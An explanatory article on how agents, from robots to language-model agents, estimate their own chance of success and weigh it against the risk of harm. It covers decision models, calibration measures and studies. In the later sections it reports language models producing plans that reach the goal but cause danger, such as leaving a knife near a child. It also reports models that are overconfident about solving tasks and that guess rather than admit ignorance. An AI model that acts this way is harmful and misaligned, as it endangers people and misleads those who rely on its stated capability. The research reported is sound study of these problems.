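# Planning when an agent is unsure of its own capability

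## Agents, plans and the chance of failure

Planning under uncertainty is the study of how an agent should choose its actions when it cannot be sure of their results. The agent may be a delivery robot, a self-driving car or a program that runs on a language model. Its actions sometimes fail, its information is incomplete, and a failure may do little harm or may injure somebody. The problem is harder when the agent is unsure of its own ability. Before acting, it must estimate how likely it is to succeed and how likely it is to do damage, then compare the attempt with the alternatives, which include leaving the job to a person.

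Operations research, the mathematical study of how to run things like factories and transport fleets, supplied the basic model in the 1950s. Classical AI planning looked for a sequence of actions that provably reaches a goal, assuming that every action has one known effect. In the 1990s several groups dropped that assumption and adopted methods from operations research, as Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) acknowledge in the first sentence of *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward by trying actions out, uses the same model but does not give the agent the probabilities in advance. Language-model agents are the most recent kind, and so far their choice has mostly been whether to answer a question or admit that they don't know.

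### The Markov decision process

Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, use the example of an office robot that fetches coffee, collects mail and tidies a laboratory. When it tries to move to the next room it succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise it stays where it is. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a situation of this kind with four ingredients:

- a set of states, each a description of the world at one moment;
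- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- rewards R(s, a), the expected gain or loss from taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state are assumed to depend only on the present state and action. If earlier events matter, as when a motor overheats after several climbs in a row, the modeller has to include their relevant effect, here the motor's temperature, in the state. Such additions quickly increase the number of states. The office robot has five possible locations, five levels of tidiness and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee, which already makes 400 states, and each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number.

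A plan, which much of the literature calls a policy, is a rule for which action to take in each situation the agent may meet. Suppose the office robot has to get through three doorways and has time for four moves. A fixed list of three moves succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. With the same motors, a plan that repeats a failed move while time remains succeeds with probability about 0.95.

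To compare plans, one computes the value of each, meaning the total reward it can expect to collect. If π(s) is the action that the plan prescribes in state s, the value satisfies

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all the states s′ that might come next. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Kaelbling and colleagues note that this discounting has the same effect as a chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the run simply ends. The best plan comes out of a similar calculation. Value iteration, a standard method, finds the best single action for an agent with one step left, uses the result to find the best action with two steps left, and carries on until the values hardly change. Success probability fits into the same scheme: give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, drop the discount, and the value of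 a state is the probability of reaching the goal from it.

The agent's capability is part of the transition function T. A 0.9 probability that a move succeeds reflects the combined effects of the wheels, motor, steering and floor. Kaelbling and colleagues start from "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics", which an agent that is unsure of its own capability does not have.

### Belief states

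An ordinary MDP also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, but real sensors make errors. The mail sensor in Boutilier and colleagues' example misses waiting mail 8% of the time and reports mail in an empty box 5% of the time. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends the model to such cases by adding a set of observations and the probability of each. The agent then acts on a belief state, a probability distribution over the states it cannot observe directly.

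Kaelbling and colleagues show how a belief state changes in a corridor of four cells. The goal is in cell 3, and the other cells look alike. The robot starts in cell 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability. Its moves succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise go the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. It moves east and does not see the goal. To find the new belief, first work out where the move could have taken it. Cell 2 receives 0.9 of the third that was in cell 1, which is 0.30. Cell 4 keeps 0.9 of its own third, again 0.30. Cell 1 gets 0.067 from moves that went wrong. The remaining probability lies on the goal cell, and the observation has ruled that cell out, so the three numbers have to be scaled up until they sum to one: 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east, still with no goal in sight, the belief in cell 4 rises to 0.736. The general rule is

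b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b),

where b is the old belief, b′ the new one, and O(s′, a, o) the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′.

If a robot tracked only the most probable state, it would act the same when it was 46% sure of its position as when it was 99% sure, and it would have no reason to read a sign or ask for directions. With a belief state, the planner needs no special rule for such actions, because the calculation already includes the benefit of a better belief later on. A belief state can also represent doubt about capability. The robot cannot see whether a brake is worn, so a modeller can make the brake's condition part of the state, and each skid then raises the probability that the brake is worn.

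### Three outcomes and four choices

One approach is to search until a plan's probability of success reaches a threshold chosen by the user. Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994) built a planner called BURIDAN that does this, described in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*. In their example, a robot has to pick up a block. Its gripper is dry with probability 0.7, and the grasp works 95% of the time with a dry gripper and 50% with a wet one. Picking the block up straight away succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815. If the robot first runs a drying action that works 80% of the time, the probability rises to 0.923. With a threshold of 0.9, BURIDAN rejects the short plan and accepts the longer one.

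That standard is adequate for blocks, where failures are all much alike, but it would also accept a plan that injured someone in every one of the 7.7% of cases where it failed. Boutilier and colleagues mention a stricter test, in which a plan must be likely enough to reach the goal and almost certain to avoid disastrous states. This test needs a separate probability for each requirement. Dependability engineering has long kept the two apart, and Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, list reliability and safety as separate attributes of a system.

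A plan can end in three ways. It succeeds if the agent reaches its goal without breaking a safety condition. It fails harmlessly if the agent misses the goal without breaking a safety condition. It fails harmfully if the agent breaks a safety condition, even if it reaches the goal. For example, a robot that knocks down a visitor and then delivers its parcel has failed harmfully.

The agent has four choices: carry out a plan, decline before starting, stop partway, or ask a person for help. Stopping partway differs from declining because, for example, a robot that halts in the middle of a ramp blocks it. Asking for help is also an action, one that uses resources and can fail.

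### A hospital delivery

Suppose a hospital robot must deliver a sample, and a successful delivery is worth 10. It can take a ramp, which is quicker and more reliable, but where losing control of a heavy machine is dangerous. It can take a corridor, where it often gets stuck behind beds and trolleys but rarely hurts anyone. Or it can ask a porter to help, which subtracts 3 for the porter's time whether or not the delivery succeeds. A harmless failure is worth 0. A harmful failure subtracts H, measured on the same scale as the 10, and for simplicity is assumed always to lose the sample too. The ramp has a 0.90 probability of success and a 0.03 probability of harmful failure, so its expected value is 0.90 × 10 − 0.03 × H. The expected values of the other two options are calculated in the same way.

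| Plan | Success | Harmless failure | Harmful failure | Expected value | H = 20 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 9 − 0.03H | 8.4 | 6.0 | −21.0 |
| Corridor | 0.80 | 0.195 | 0.005 | 8 − 0.005H | 7.9 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Porter | 0.97 | 0.029 | 0.001 | 6.7 − 0.001H | 6.68 | 6.6 | 5.7 |

The ramp and the corridor are equally good when 9 − 0.03H = 8 − 0.005H, which gives H = 40. The corridor and the porter are equally good when 8 − 0.005H = 6.7 − 0.001H, which gives H = 325. So the ramp is best for H below 40, the corridor between 40 and 325, and the porter above 325. If declining is worth 0, then above H = 6,700 even the porter's one-in-a-thousand risk is too high, and the robot should leave the sample where it is.

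Over a wide range of H, the corridor is a better route than the ramp because it causes harm only a sixth as often, even though it fails twice as often. An agent that ranked its plans by success probability alone would never choose the corridor.

Much depends on H, the penalty for a harmful failure. One may well object to weighing an injured patient against delivered samples, but a hospital that sends its robot up the ramp has in effect set H below 40, even if nobody wrote the number down. The main alternative is a chance constraint, a cap on the probability of harmful failure that applies however valuable the task is. Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne (2019), in *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose one for self-driving cars, with a policymaker setting the acceptable risk of collision. A cap of 0.01 would rule out the ramp for the hospital robot. Somebody still has to choose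 the cap, and it cannot be zero, since all three plans carry some risk.

### When an attempt is worth making

Often there is just one plan on offer, and the agent must decide whether to try it. Let success gain G, let failure lose L, and let declining be worth nothing. If p is the success probability, an attempt has expected value pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive when p(G + L) > L, so the agent should attempt the task only if

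p > L / (G + L).

The threshold probability of success is 0.5 when a failure loses as much as a success gains, and 0.9 when it loses nine times as much.

*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces this rule in medicine to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis should treat if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which is L/(G + L) with G as the benefit and L as the harm. If the benefit of treating a sick patient is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, the doctor should treat when the chance of disease is above 10%. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a 1980 version with two thresholds: the doctor does nothing below the lower one, treats above the upper one, and orders a test in between.

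In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave written cases of pulmonary embolism and leukaemia to 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians. Fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, as the expected-value rule predicts. However, a model that also included regret and intuition matched their answers better than expected value alone, even though the instructions stated the calculated threshold. With 41 people this is modest evidence, but it suggests that the rule is better taken as advice than as a description of how people decide.

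When language models are tested, the threshold depends on how answers are scored. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This makes L zero in the formula, so the threshold is also zero and guessing is always at least as good as admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

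Training a model to behave this way has proved harder than writing down the rule. In an earlier attempt by another group, the model's rate of wrong answers barely changed with the confidence target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to a training step that divides rewards by their spread. In most cases this cancels the size of the penalty and so removes nearly all information about the target. They removed the step and reduced the largest penalties. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their smaller model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%. Both changes are in the right direction, but 81% is well below the 90% that the highest target requires.

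The rule assumes that declining has a value of zero, but doing nothing usually has some downside. If declining is worth d, the threshold becomes (L + d)/(G + L). With G = 10 and L = 30, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.65 when an undelivered sample is a loss of 4 to the hospital (d = −4). Pauker and Kassirer's equations, as presented in *The threshold model revisited*, account for this by also assigning a utility to untreated patients.

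Using a single L is a more serious problem because it treats a wrong turn and a broken hip as equally bad. Kalai and colleagues concede that their scheme ignores differences in the size of errors. Setting L to the average loss over all the ways of failing fixes this. On the ramp, 3 failures in 10 are harmful, so L = 0.3H, and the success probability of 0.90 clears the threshold as long as H is below 300. In the corridor, only 1 failure in 40 is harmful, so L = 0.025H, and a success probability of 0.80 clears the threshold up to H = 1,600. As H rises, the robot should therefore give up the ramp first, even though the ramp is more likely to succeed. A plan that clears the threshold may still not be the best one available. At H = 200, the ramp clears it with an expected value of 3, but the corridor has an expected value of 7.

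## What an agent's success probability is a probability of

An agent's success probability is the probability that a given agent, following a given plan in a given environment, reaches its goal, judged on the available information. "This robot has a 90% chance" is incomplete because it leaves out the plan, environment, goal and information. *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems*, by Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich, similarly defines proficiency relative to a goal, an environment, and the agent's sensors, computing resources and moving parts.

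Kushmerick and colleagues describe a block-grasping robot whose grasp is less reliable when its gripper is wet. The table uses this robot to show how much each element matters, changing one at a time. The figures for the new gripper and the damp room are invented.

| What changes | New situation | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The robot picks up the block straight away | 0.815 |
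| Agent | A new gripper works 80% of the time when wet, instead of 50% | 0.905 |
| Plan | The robot runs its drying action first | 0.923 |
| Environment | In a damp room the gripper is dry 40% of the time, instead of 70% | 0.68 |
| Information | A sensor shows that the gripper is wet | 0.50 |

In the last row nothing physical has changed. The gripper was wet already, and the robot has found out.

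An agent's probability of success also depends on its goal. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a delivery truck that has to avoid a gang of doughnut thieves on motorcycles. With the same truck, roads and thieves, the chance of success falls if the truck has less time or must make an extra stop.

People also cause confusion when they apply an average success rate to a single job. If a robot completes 99% of its deliveries by day and 60% by night, with equal numbers of each, its average of about 80% is off by about 20 percentage points for every trip. Gautam and colleagues suggest saying that an agent is proficient "at" a goal when the claim covers one system in one environment, and "within" a range of systems and environments when it covers several.

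### Chance and ignorance

Suppose two robots each have a 0.8 probability of opening a door. The first robot's hand slips at random one time in five. The second robot has never tried this type of handle, and there is an 80% chance that its hand fits. If it fits, the robot always opens the door, and if not, it never does. For two doors with the same handle, the first robot's chance of opening both is 0.64, while the second's is still 0.8. After one success, the first robot's probability of opening the next door stays at 0.8, while the second's rises to 1. A practice door would therefore show whether the second robot's hand fits but wouldn't change the estimate for the first. A planner that stores only the number 0.8 cannot take this difference into account.

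*Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) extended an existing robot control system so that a Nao, a small humanoid robot, could answer questions about its own chances of success. If the robot has no record for a task, it multiplies the success probabilities of the steps, assuming 0.5 for any basic movement it has never tried. For the seven-step dance in the paper's demonstration, if every step were untried, the robot would put its chance of success at 0.5⁷, or less than 1%, even if its motors were perfect. The 0.5 reflects a lack of experience, so multiplying it makes the robot predict almost certain failure without evidence that it would fail.

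Israelsen and colleagues therefore compute several indicators. One measures the risk of bad luck that remains even when the agent's model is right and its plan is good. Others measure how well the model fits the world and how good a plan the agent can find with limited computing power. The researchers have worked out detailed calculations only for luck and plan quality. How to measure model fit, which matters most to an agent unsure of its own ability, is still largely an open problem.

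### Cases that test the definition

Suppose a robot could fetch a parcel by going through the loading bay, but its planner runs out of time before considering that route. Zhang and Kambhampati (2014), in *Learning of Agent Capability Models with Applications in Multi-agent Planning*, define a capability as the existence of a plan that leads from one partly described state to another. By that definition the robot can fetch the parcel. Its success probability is nevertheless zero if its planner returns no plan. Someone deciding whether to buy a faster computer needs to know that a plan exists, while someone deciding whether to send the robot out this afternoon needs the chance that it will find one and carry it out. If the planner's search is partly random, that chance is

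Σ Pr(the planner returns π) × Pr(success | π),

where the sum runs over the plans π that the planner might return.

Another difficulty is that an agent may have no comparable past cases. Suppose a robot has succeeded on 90% of dry ramps and 60% of icy car parks, and now faces its first icy ramp. Neither figure is a frequency for icy ramps. One can still assign a probability using physics or the records of similar machines, but the answer depends mostly on which past cases one assumes are alike.

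Acting on an estimate can also change the outcome. In Zhang and Kambhampati's example, a manager learns that temporary workers deliver more parcels when they have a trolley, so the manager has a robot put one in the van. If deliveries then go up, the old estimate no longer matches the results, but it was not a mistake, because it applied to a plan that the manager has since replaced.

The problem is harder when the agent's own estimate controls how it acts. Suppose a robot succeeds 95% of the time when it drives slowly and 85% of the time when it drives fast, and it drives slowly whenever it estimates its chance of success at below 0.9. No single estimate can be correct, because any estimate below 0.9 makes the true probability 0.95, and any other estimate makes it 0.85. The robot can avoid this by estimating each plan's success probability separately and then choosing a plan, which is why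 the definition has to include the plan. Even then, if the robot declines every job it rates poorly, its records will contain no evidence about whether those ratings were right.

### How step reliability compounds

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failure ends the attempt, then the agent completes the task with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps, this is 0.366 when p is 0.99 and 0.905 when p is 0.999. To have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps, an agent must fail no more than about once in 9,500 steps on average.

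An agent's probability of success changes as the run goes on. If each of 100 steps has a 0.99 chance of success, an agent that has completed the first 50 has a 0.605 chance of finishing. Midway through its dance, Frasca and colleagues' robot still gives the figure for the whole dance. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes an agent that redoes its estimate whenever a quick statistical test shows that its observations have departed from its model's predictions.

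Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding argument to language-model agents. He measured a task's length by the time a person would need for it, and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that time. Each agent then has a half-life h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its success probability on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). It should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as h. However, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), the source of Ord's data, found that the 80% length was only a quarter to a sixth of the 50% length. Success therefore falls more gradually with length than a constant failure rate predicts.

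Later analyses fitted the curve exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and a κ below 1 means that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. A ratio of four to six corresponds to a κ between about 0.8 and 0.6. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), one such analysis put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and Ord has withdrawn his constant-rate hypothesis. The paper also warns that a κ below 1 does not show that agents become more reliable as they work. The average over easy and hard tasks would have the same shape if each task had its own constant failure rate, because the attempts that last longest are mostly on the easy tasks. Telling the two explanations apart requires repeated runs of the same task.

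Errors with a shared cause have a similar effect. Suppose a robot's camera is clean on half its runs, giving a 0.999 chance of success per step, and dirty on the other half, giving 0.981. The average is 0.99 per step, but the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.53, compared with 0.366 if failures were independent, because the failures are concentrated in the runs with a dirty camera. Shared causes lower the chance of success when a plan relies on second attempts. The office robot with three doorways and time for four moves had a 0.95 chance because a repeated move was as likely to work as the first. If every failure came from a locked door, repeating the move wouldn't help, and the chance would drop back to 0.73.

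An agent can still succeed after making an error if it notices and corrects the error. If an agent repairs nine in ten errors, a 1% failure rate per step falls to 0.1%, and the probability of completing 100 steps rises from 0.366 to 0.905. When Kwa and colleagues read failed runs, they found that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. The models still struggled in settings without clear feedback, as one would expect, since an agent has to notice an error before it can repair it.

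### Simulation

An agent with a model of its task can simulate its plan many times and count the successes. The robot in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) ran 100 simulations for each task and used the spread of rewards to report its confidence to its human partner, on a scale from "very bad" to "very good".

Israelsen and colleagues give a formula for such a score, based on a minimum acceptable outcome. U is the average amount by which outcomes exceed this minimum, counting shortfalls as zero, and L is the average shortfall, counting all other outcomes as zero. In its simplest form, the score is (U − L)/(U + L), which lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the hospital robot's penalty for a harmful failure is H = 100 and its minimum acceptable outcome is 0. The ramp has U = 9 and L = 3, which gives a score of 0.5. The corridor has U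 = 8 and L = 0.5, which gives 0.88. The corridor scores higher even though the robot is less likely to succeed there.

Frasca and colleagues suggest using simulation to estimate missing step probabilities, but point out that the robot would need accurate models of the objects it handles. Running more simulations reduces sampling error but does not correct a wrong model. Gautam and colleagues propose that the agent check its model by recording what each of its actions led to and comparing the frequencies with the transition probabilities it used for planning. If they differ a lot, the agent reports that its model is probably not good enough for the mission.

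### A learned value function

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) describes SayCan, an early system for connecting a language model to a robot. SayCan estimates success one skill at a time. The language model scores how useful each skill would be as the next step in carrying out an instruction, and a learned value function estimates the probability that the skill would succeed from the current state. SayCan multiplies the two numbers, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product.

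Suppose somebody asks the robot to wipe up a spill. "Pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for usefulness, but with no sponge in sight its chance of success is 0.1, so the product is 0.06. "Find a sponge" might score 0.3 for usefulness and 0.9 for success, giving 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. The product only ranks skills and is not the probability of cleaning up the spill. The value function, which estimates each skill's chance of success, is reliable only in situations similar to those it was trained on.

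### Capability models

Often nobody has a record of the individual steps, and a manager may know only which parcels arrived. Zhang and Kambhampati's capability models can learn from start and end states alone. An expert first draws a network of causes in which, for example, having money affects having a trolley, which affects delivery. For each combination of causes, the model keeps two counts, a and b, and estimates the probability as a/(a + b). Each success adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b. Starting from a = b = 1, eight successes and two failures give 9/12, or 0.75.

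The total a + b measures how much evidence supports the estimate. New results quickly change an estimate of 0.75 based on counts of 9 and 3, but hardly change one based on 900 and 300. Frasca and colleagues' robot raised its estimate from 0.9 to 0.917 after one successful dance. The change would be the same if the original 0.9 had the weight of five earlier dances, since (4.5 + 1)/(5 + 1) = 0.917.

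Zhang and Kambhampati's definition differs from what the model learns. If a worker could have delivered a parcel with a trolley but did not think of renting one, the delivery counts as a failure even though a plan existed. The learned number is therefore closer to the worker's chance of success than to the probability that a plan exists. That is probably more useful to a manager deciding whom to send. A more serious limitation is that the model does not show which steps the worker will take, so a planner cannot check them for danger.

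### Assumption-alignment tracking

A robot's designers can also list the assumptions its decision program makes, such as that the camera image is undistorted, and write a small program to check each one. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich explain in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* how this method, called assumption-alignment tracking, turns the checks into a success probability. The planner predicts the remaining time, or another performance measure, as if every assumption held. The robot then multiplies this prediction by a factor η, taken from the past cases whose check results were most like the present ones, and adds the time already spent.

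Suppose the robot has used 40 seconds of a 130-second limit and its planner predicts another 60. It will finish in time if η is at most 1.5. If 12 of the 15 nearest past cases, all equally close, had an η of 1.5 or less, the success probability is 0.8.

This calculation gives a number even when the nearest past case is nothing like the present one, as with the icy ramp. Cao and colleagues therefore added a separate model that estimates whether the first prediction of success or failure is correct. Its inputs are the distance to the nearest past cases, the confidence of the first prediction, the share of the expected total cost already spent, and the share of the task completed.

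The check was tested on a simulated robot driving to its charger and on a real robot arm arranging blocks. For the arm, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 24.4% for the first estimate and 2.6% for the second-level check. A standard correction of the first estimate did slightly better, at 1.8%. On discrimination, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the check scored 0.948 and the first estimate 0.774. These two scores are not quite comparable, because the first estimate has to separate successes from failures, while the check has to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. In the driving task, giving the extra training data to the first model raised its score to 0.985, above the check's 0.939.

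The confidence of the first prediction alone scored only about 0.57 on both tasks. The best single input was the share of the task completed, so some of the check's accuracy probably comes from predictions made late in the task, when it is too late to decide whether to start.

Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex agent depends on far too many assumptions to list, and that a broken assumption does not always make the agent fail. The second objection can be answered fairly well, since the factor η is learned from what happened when assumptions were broken. The first is harder to answer, because no program checks for a problem that no designer thought of.

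### Likely success is not safety

An agent can reach its goal and do harm on the way, so the number of goals it reaches is a poor measure of safety. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, measured the difference with 12,279 robot planning tasks. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can leave the knife on the table or shut it in a drawer. Both plans reach the goal, but the first leaves the knife within the child's reach.

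Each language model received a formal description of the starting state, the goal and the available actions. The description included facts such as the child's position, but did not label any action as dangerous. A program then checked the plan step by step against hidden danger rules. The main test covered 23 models on 1,044 tasks, selected because a panel of seven models had found them difficult. Zhang and colleagues used four measures:

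- feasibility (F), the share of tasks on which the plan reaches the goal, harmfully or not;
- safety (S), the share on which it reaches the goal without triggering a danger;
- safety precision (S/F), the share of working plans that are safe;
- safety intention (SI), the share of all plans that trigger no danger, where the program makes each action possible so that it can also check plans that would not work.

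| Model | F | S/F | SI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 99.6% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.7% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5% | 41.2% | 52.0% |

Gemini-3-Pro-Preview failed to give a valid plan on only 0.4% of the tasks and gave dangerous plans on 28.7%. (The paper's abstract has 28.3%, and the higher figure seems to include the invalid plans.) An agent that used F as its success probability would go ahead with almost all of these tasks.

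Zhang and colleagues explain the results by approximating the rate of safe task completion (S) as feasibility (F) times safety intention (SI). Among the 18 open-source models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 26.8 percentage points in feasibility and only 4.5 in safety intention. They conclude that larger models complete more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans work, and much less because they are better at avoiding danger. Turning on reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's feasibility from about 51% to 99%, because the model used the extra computation to find working plans it had previously missed, but its safety intention rose only from 46% to 57%. Three proprietary reasoning models reached safety intention scores of 71% to 81%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training methods account for these higher scores, but the companies have not published enough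 detail to check.

The approximation fits the 23 models closely, partly because it is necessarily exact at the extremes. If all of a model's plans work, S equals SI, and if none work, S is zero. In between, it overestimates S. For Llama-3.1-405B, it predicts that 27% of tasks end safely at the goal, but the true figure is 21.6%. Only 41% of that model's working plans were safe, compared with about 64% of its unworkable ones. So one cannot assume that reaching the goal and avoiding harm are independent.

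The 28.7% is a frequency over a deliberately difficult set of tasks, for a model tested in November 2025, not the probability that a particular robot will do harm on a particular job. The benchmark also gives every action one certain effect, so it leaves out accidents in which a robot carries out a good plan badly. Its tidy task descriptions probably make the models look safer than they would be in practice. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant actions to 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini still reached the goal almost every time, but its safety rate fell by 22.9 percentage points.

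## Whether agents can judge their own chances

The rule for deciding whether an attempt is worth making requires a probability of success, and the easiest way to get one from a language-model agent is to ask it. Several groups have tested how accurate these estimates are, mostly on programming tasks, because automatic tests can show whether the agent succeeded. Nearly all the agents were overconfident, and their estimates were of only limited use in predicting which tasks they would complete.

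### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds, so that about 70% of the jobs it rates at 0.7 succeed. It discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to jobs that succeed than to jobs that fail. Three measures are common. In each, p is the agent's stated probability that a job will succeed, and y is 1 if the job succeeds and 0 if it fails.

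- Expected calibration error (ECE): sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, find the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, counting each bin by the number of jobs in it. Zero is best.
- Brier score: the average of (p − y)². Zero is best, and an agent that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve): the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

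Suppose two agents face the same ten jobs, and both would complete the same five. Agent A gives every job a 0.5 chance of success. Agent B gives a 0.95 chance to the five it would complete and 0.85 to the five it would fail.

| Agent | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1 |

If there is time for only five jobs, agent B can use its forecasts to pick the right five, while agent A's forecasts don't help it choose. Now suppose there is time for all ten, and a success gains 1 while a failure loses 3, so a job is worth attempting only if its probability of success is above 0.75. Agent A correctly declines every job, while agent B accepts them all and loses 10 overall. Choosing among jobs with equal stakes therefore requires discrimination, while comparing a job with a fixed threshold requires calibration, at least near the threshold.

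Agent A's perfect ECE shows how little that measure can mean on its own. It also depends on where the bins are drawn, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out. The Brier score is harder to fool. If the true chance of success is q, the expected score for a forecast of p is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

which is lowest when p = q. However, the term q(1 − q) depends on the difficulty of the jobs, so it can be misleading to compare the Brier scores of agents with different success rates.

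*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a real case that resembles agent B. A language model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its forecasts averaged 0.617, but it settled only nine. The forecasts ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled three of the nine conjectures it had rated at 0.8 or more, and only three of the 61 it had rated below 0.7. But its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than it would have got by always answering 0.5. None of its forecasts was below 0.5, so if each success had gained 1 point and each failure had lost 1, it would have had no reason to decline any of the conjectures and would have ended with a score of −69.

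### Forecasts before a coding task

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models. The first used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python tasks. The researchers asked each model for its chance of solving a task, told it not to solve the task yet, and warned that failing later would be a very serious mistake. The model attempted the task in a separate run.

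Every model overestimated its success rate, and most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones and seemed better at predicting which tasks they would solve, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The experiment measures first impressions, because Barkan and colleagues turned off the hidden reasoning that newer models do before they answer. With it on, a model could have solved the whole task before forecasting whether it would succeed.

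In the second experiment, each model received nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. For every contract the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It could see all its earlier contracts, but it learned the outcome only of those it had accepted.

Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with slight adjustments for two models released later. Each model worked through 512 (2⁹) rows of nine contracts, one for each possible arrangement of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so exactly half of the contracts at every position were solvable. A model that accepted everything or declined everything would average zero, and a perfect forecaster would average $0.50 per contract. Leaving out the tasks that only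 some models could solve probably made solvable and unsolvable tasks easier to tell apart than they would be in ordinary work.

GPT-4.1's forecasts and acceptance rate hardly changed after its failures, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time. Its profit rose even though its AUROC did not improve, because its ranking of contracts had been somewhat informative from the start. Suppose a model can solve 65% of the contracts in the half it ranks highest. Accepting only that half earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35), or $0.15 per contract offered, whereas accepting every contract earned nothing.

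The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more, again mainly by accepting fewer contracts. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so greater general capability did not guarantee better choices. Even by the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above the true rate of 0.5.

### Sound choices from inflated estimates

A model can lose money because its estimates of its chances are wrong or because it uses them badly. To separate the two, Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by how much the model had earned so far. In each group, they looked for a threshold such that the model accepted a contract if its estimated chance of success was above the threshold and declined it otherwise. These thresholds reproduced nearly all of the model's decisions.

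The thresholds also imply how much each model cares about gains and losses. At the threshold t, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is the money earned so far and u(w) is its value to the model. Set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. If a model that has earned nothing demands a 0.7 chance before accepting, then u(−1) = −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, which means that losing a dollar counts 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this sense. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose roughly rationally given their estimates, and did poorly because the estimates were too high.

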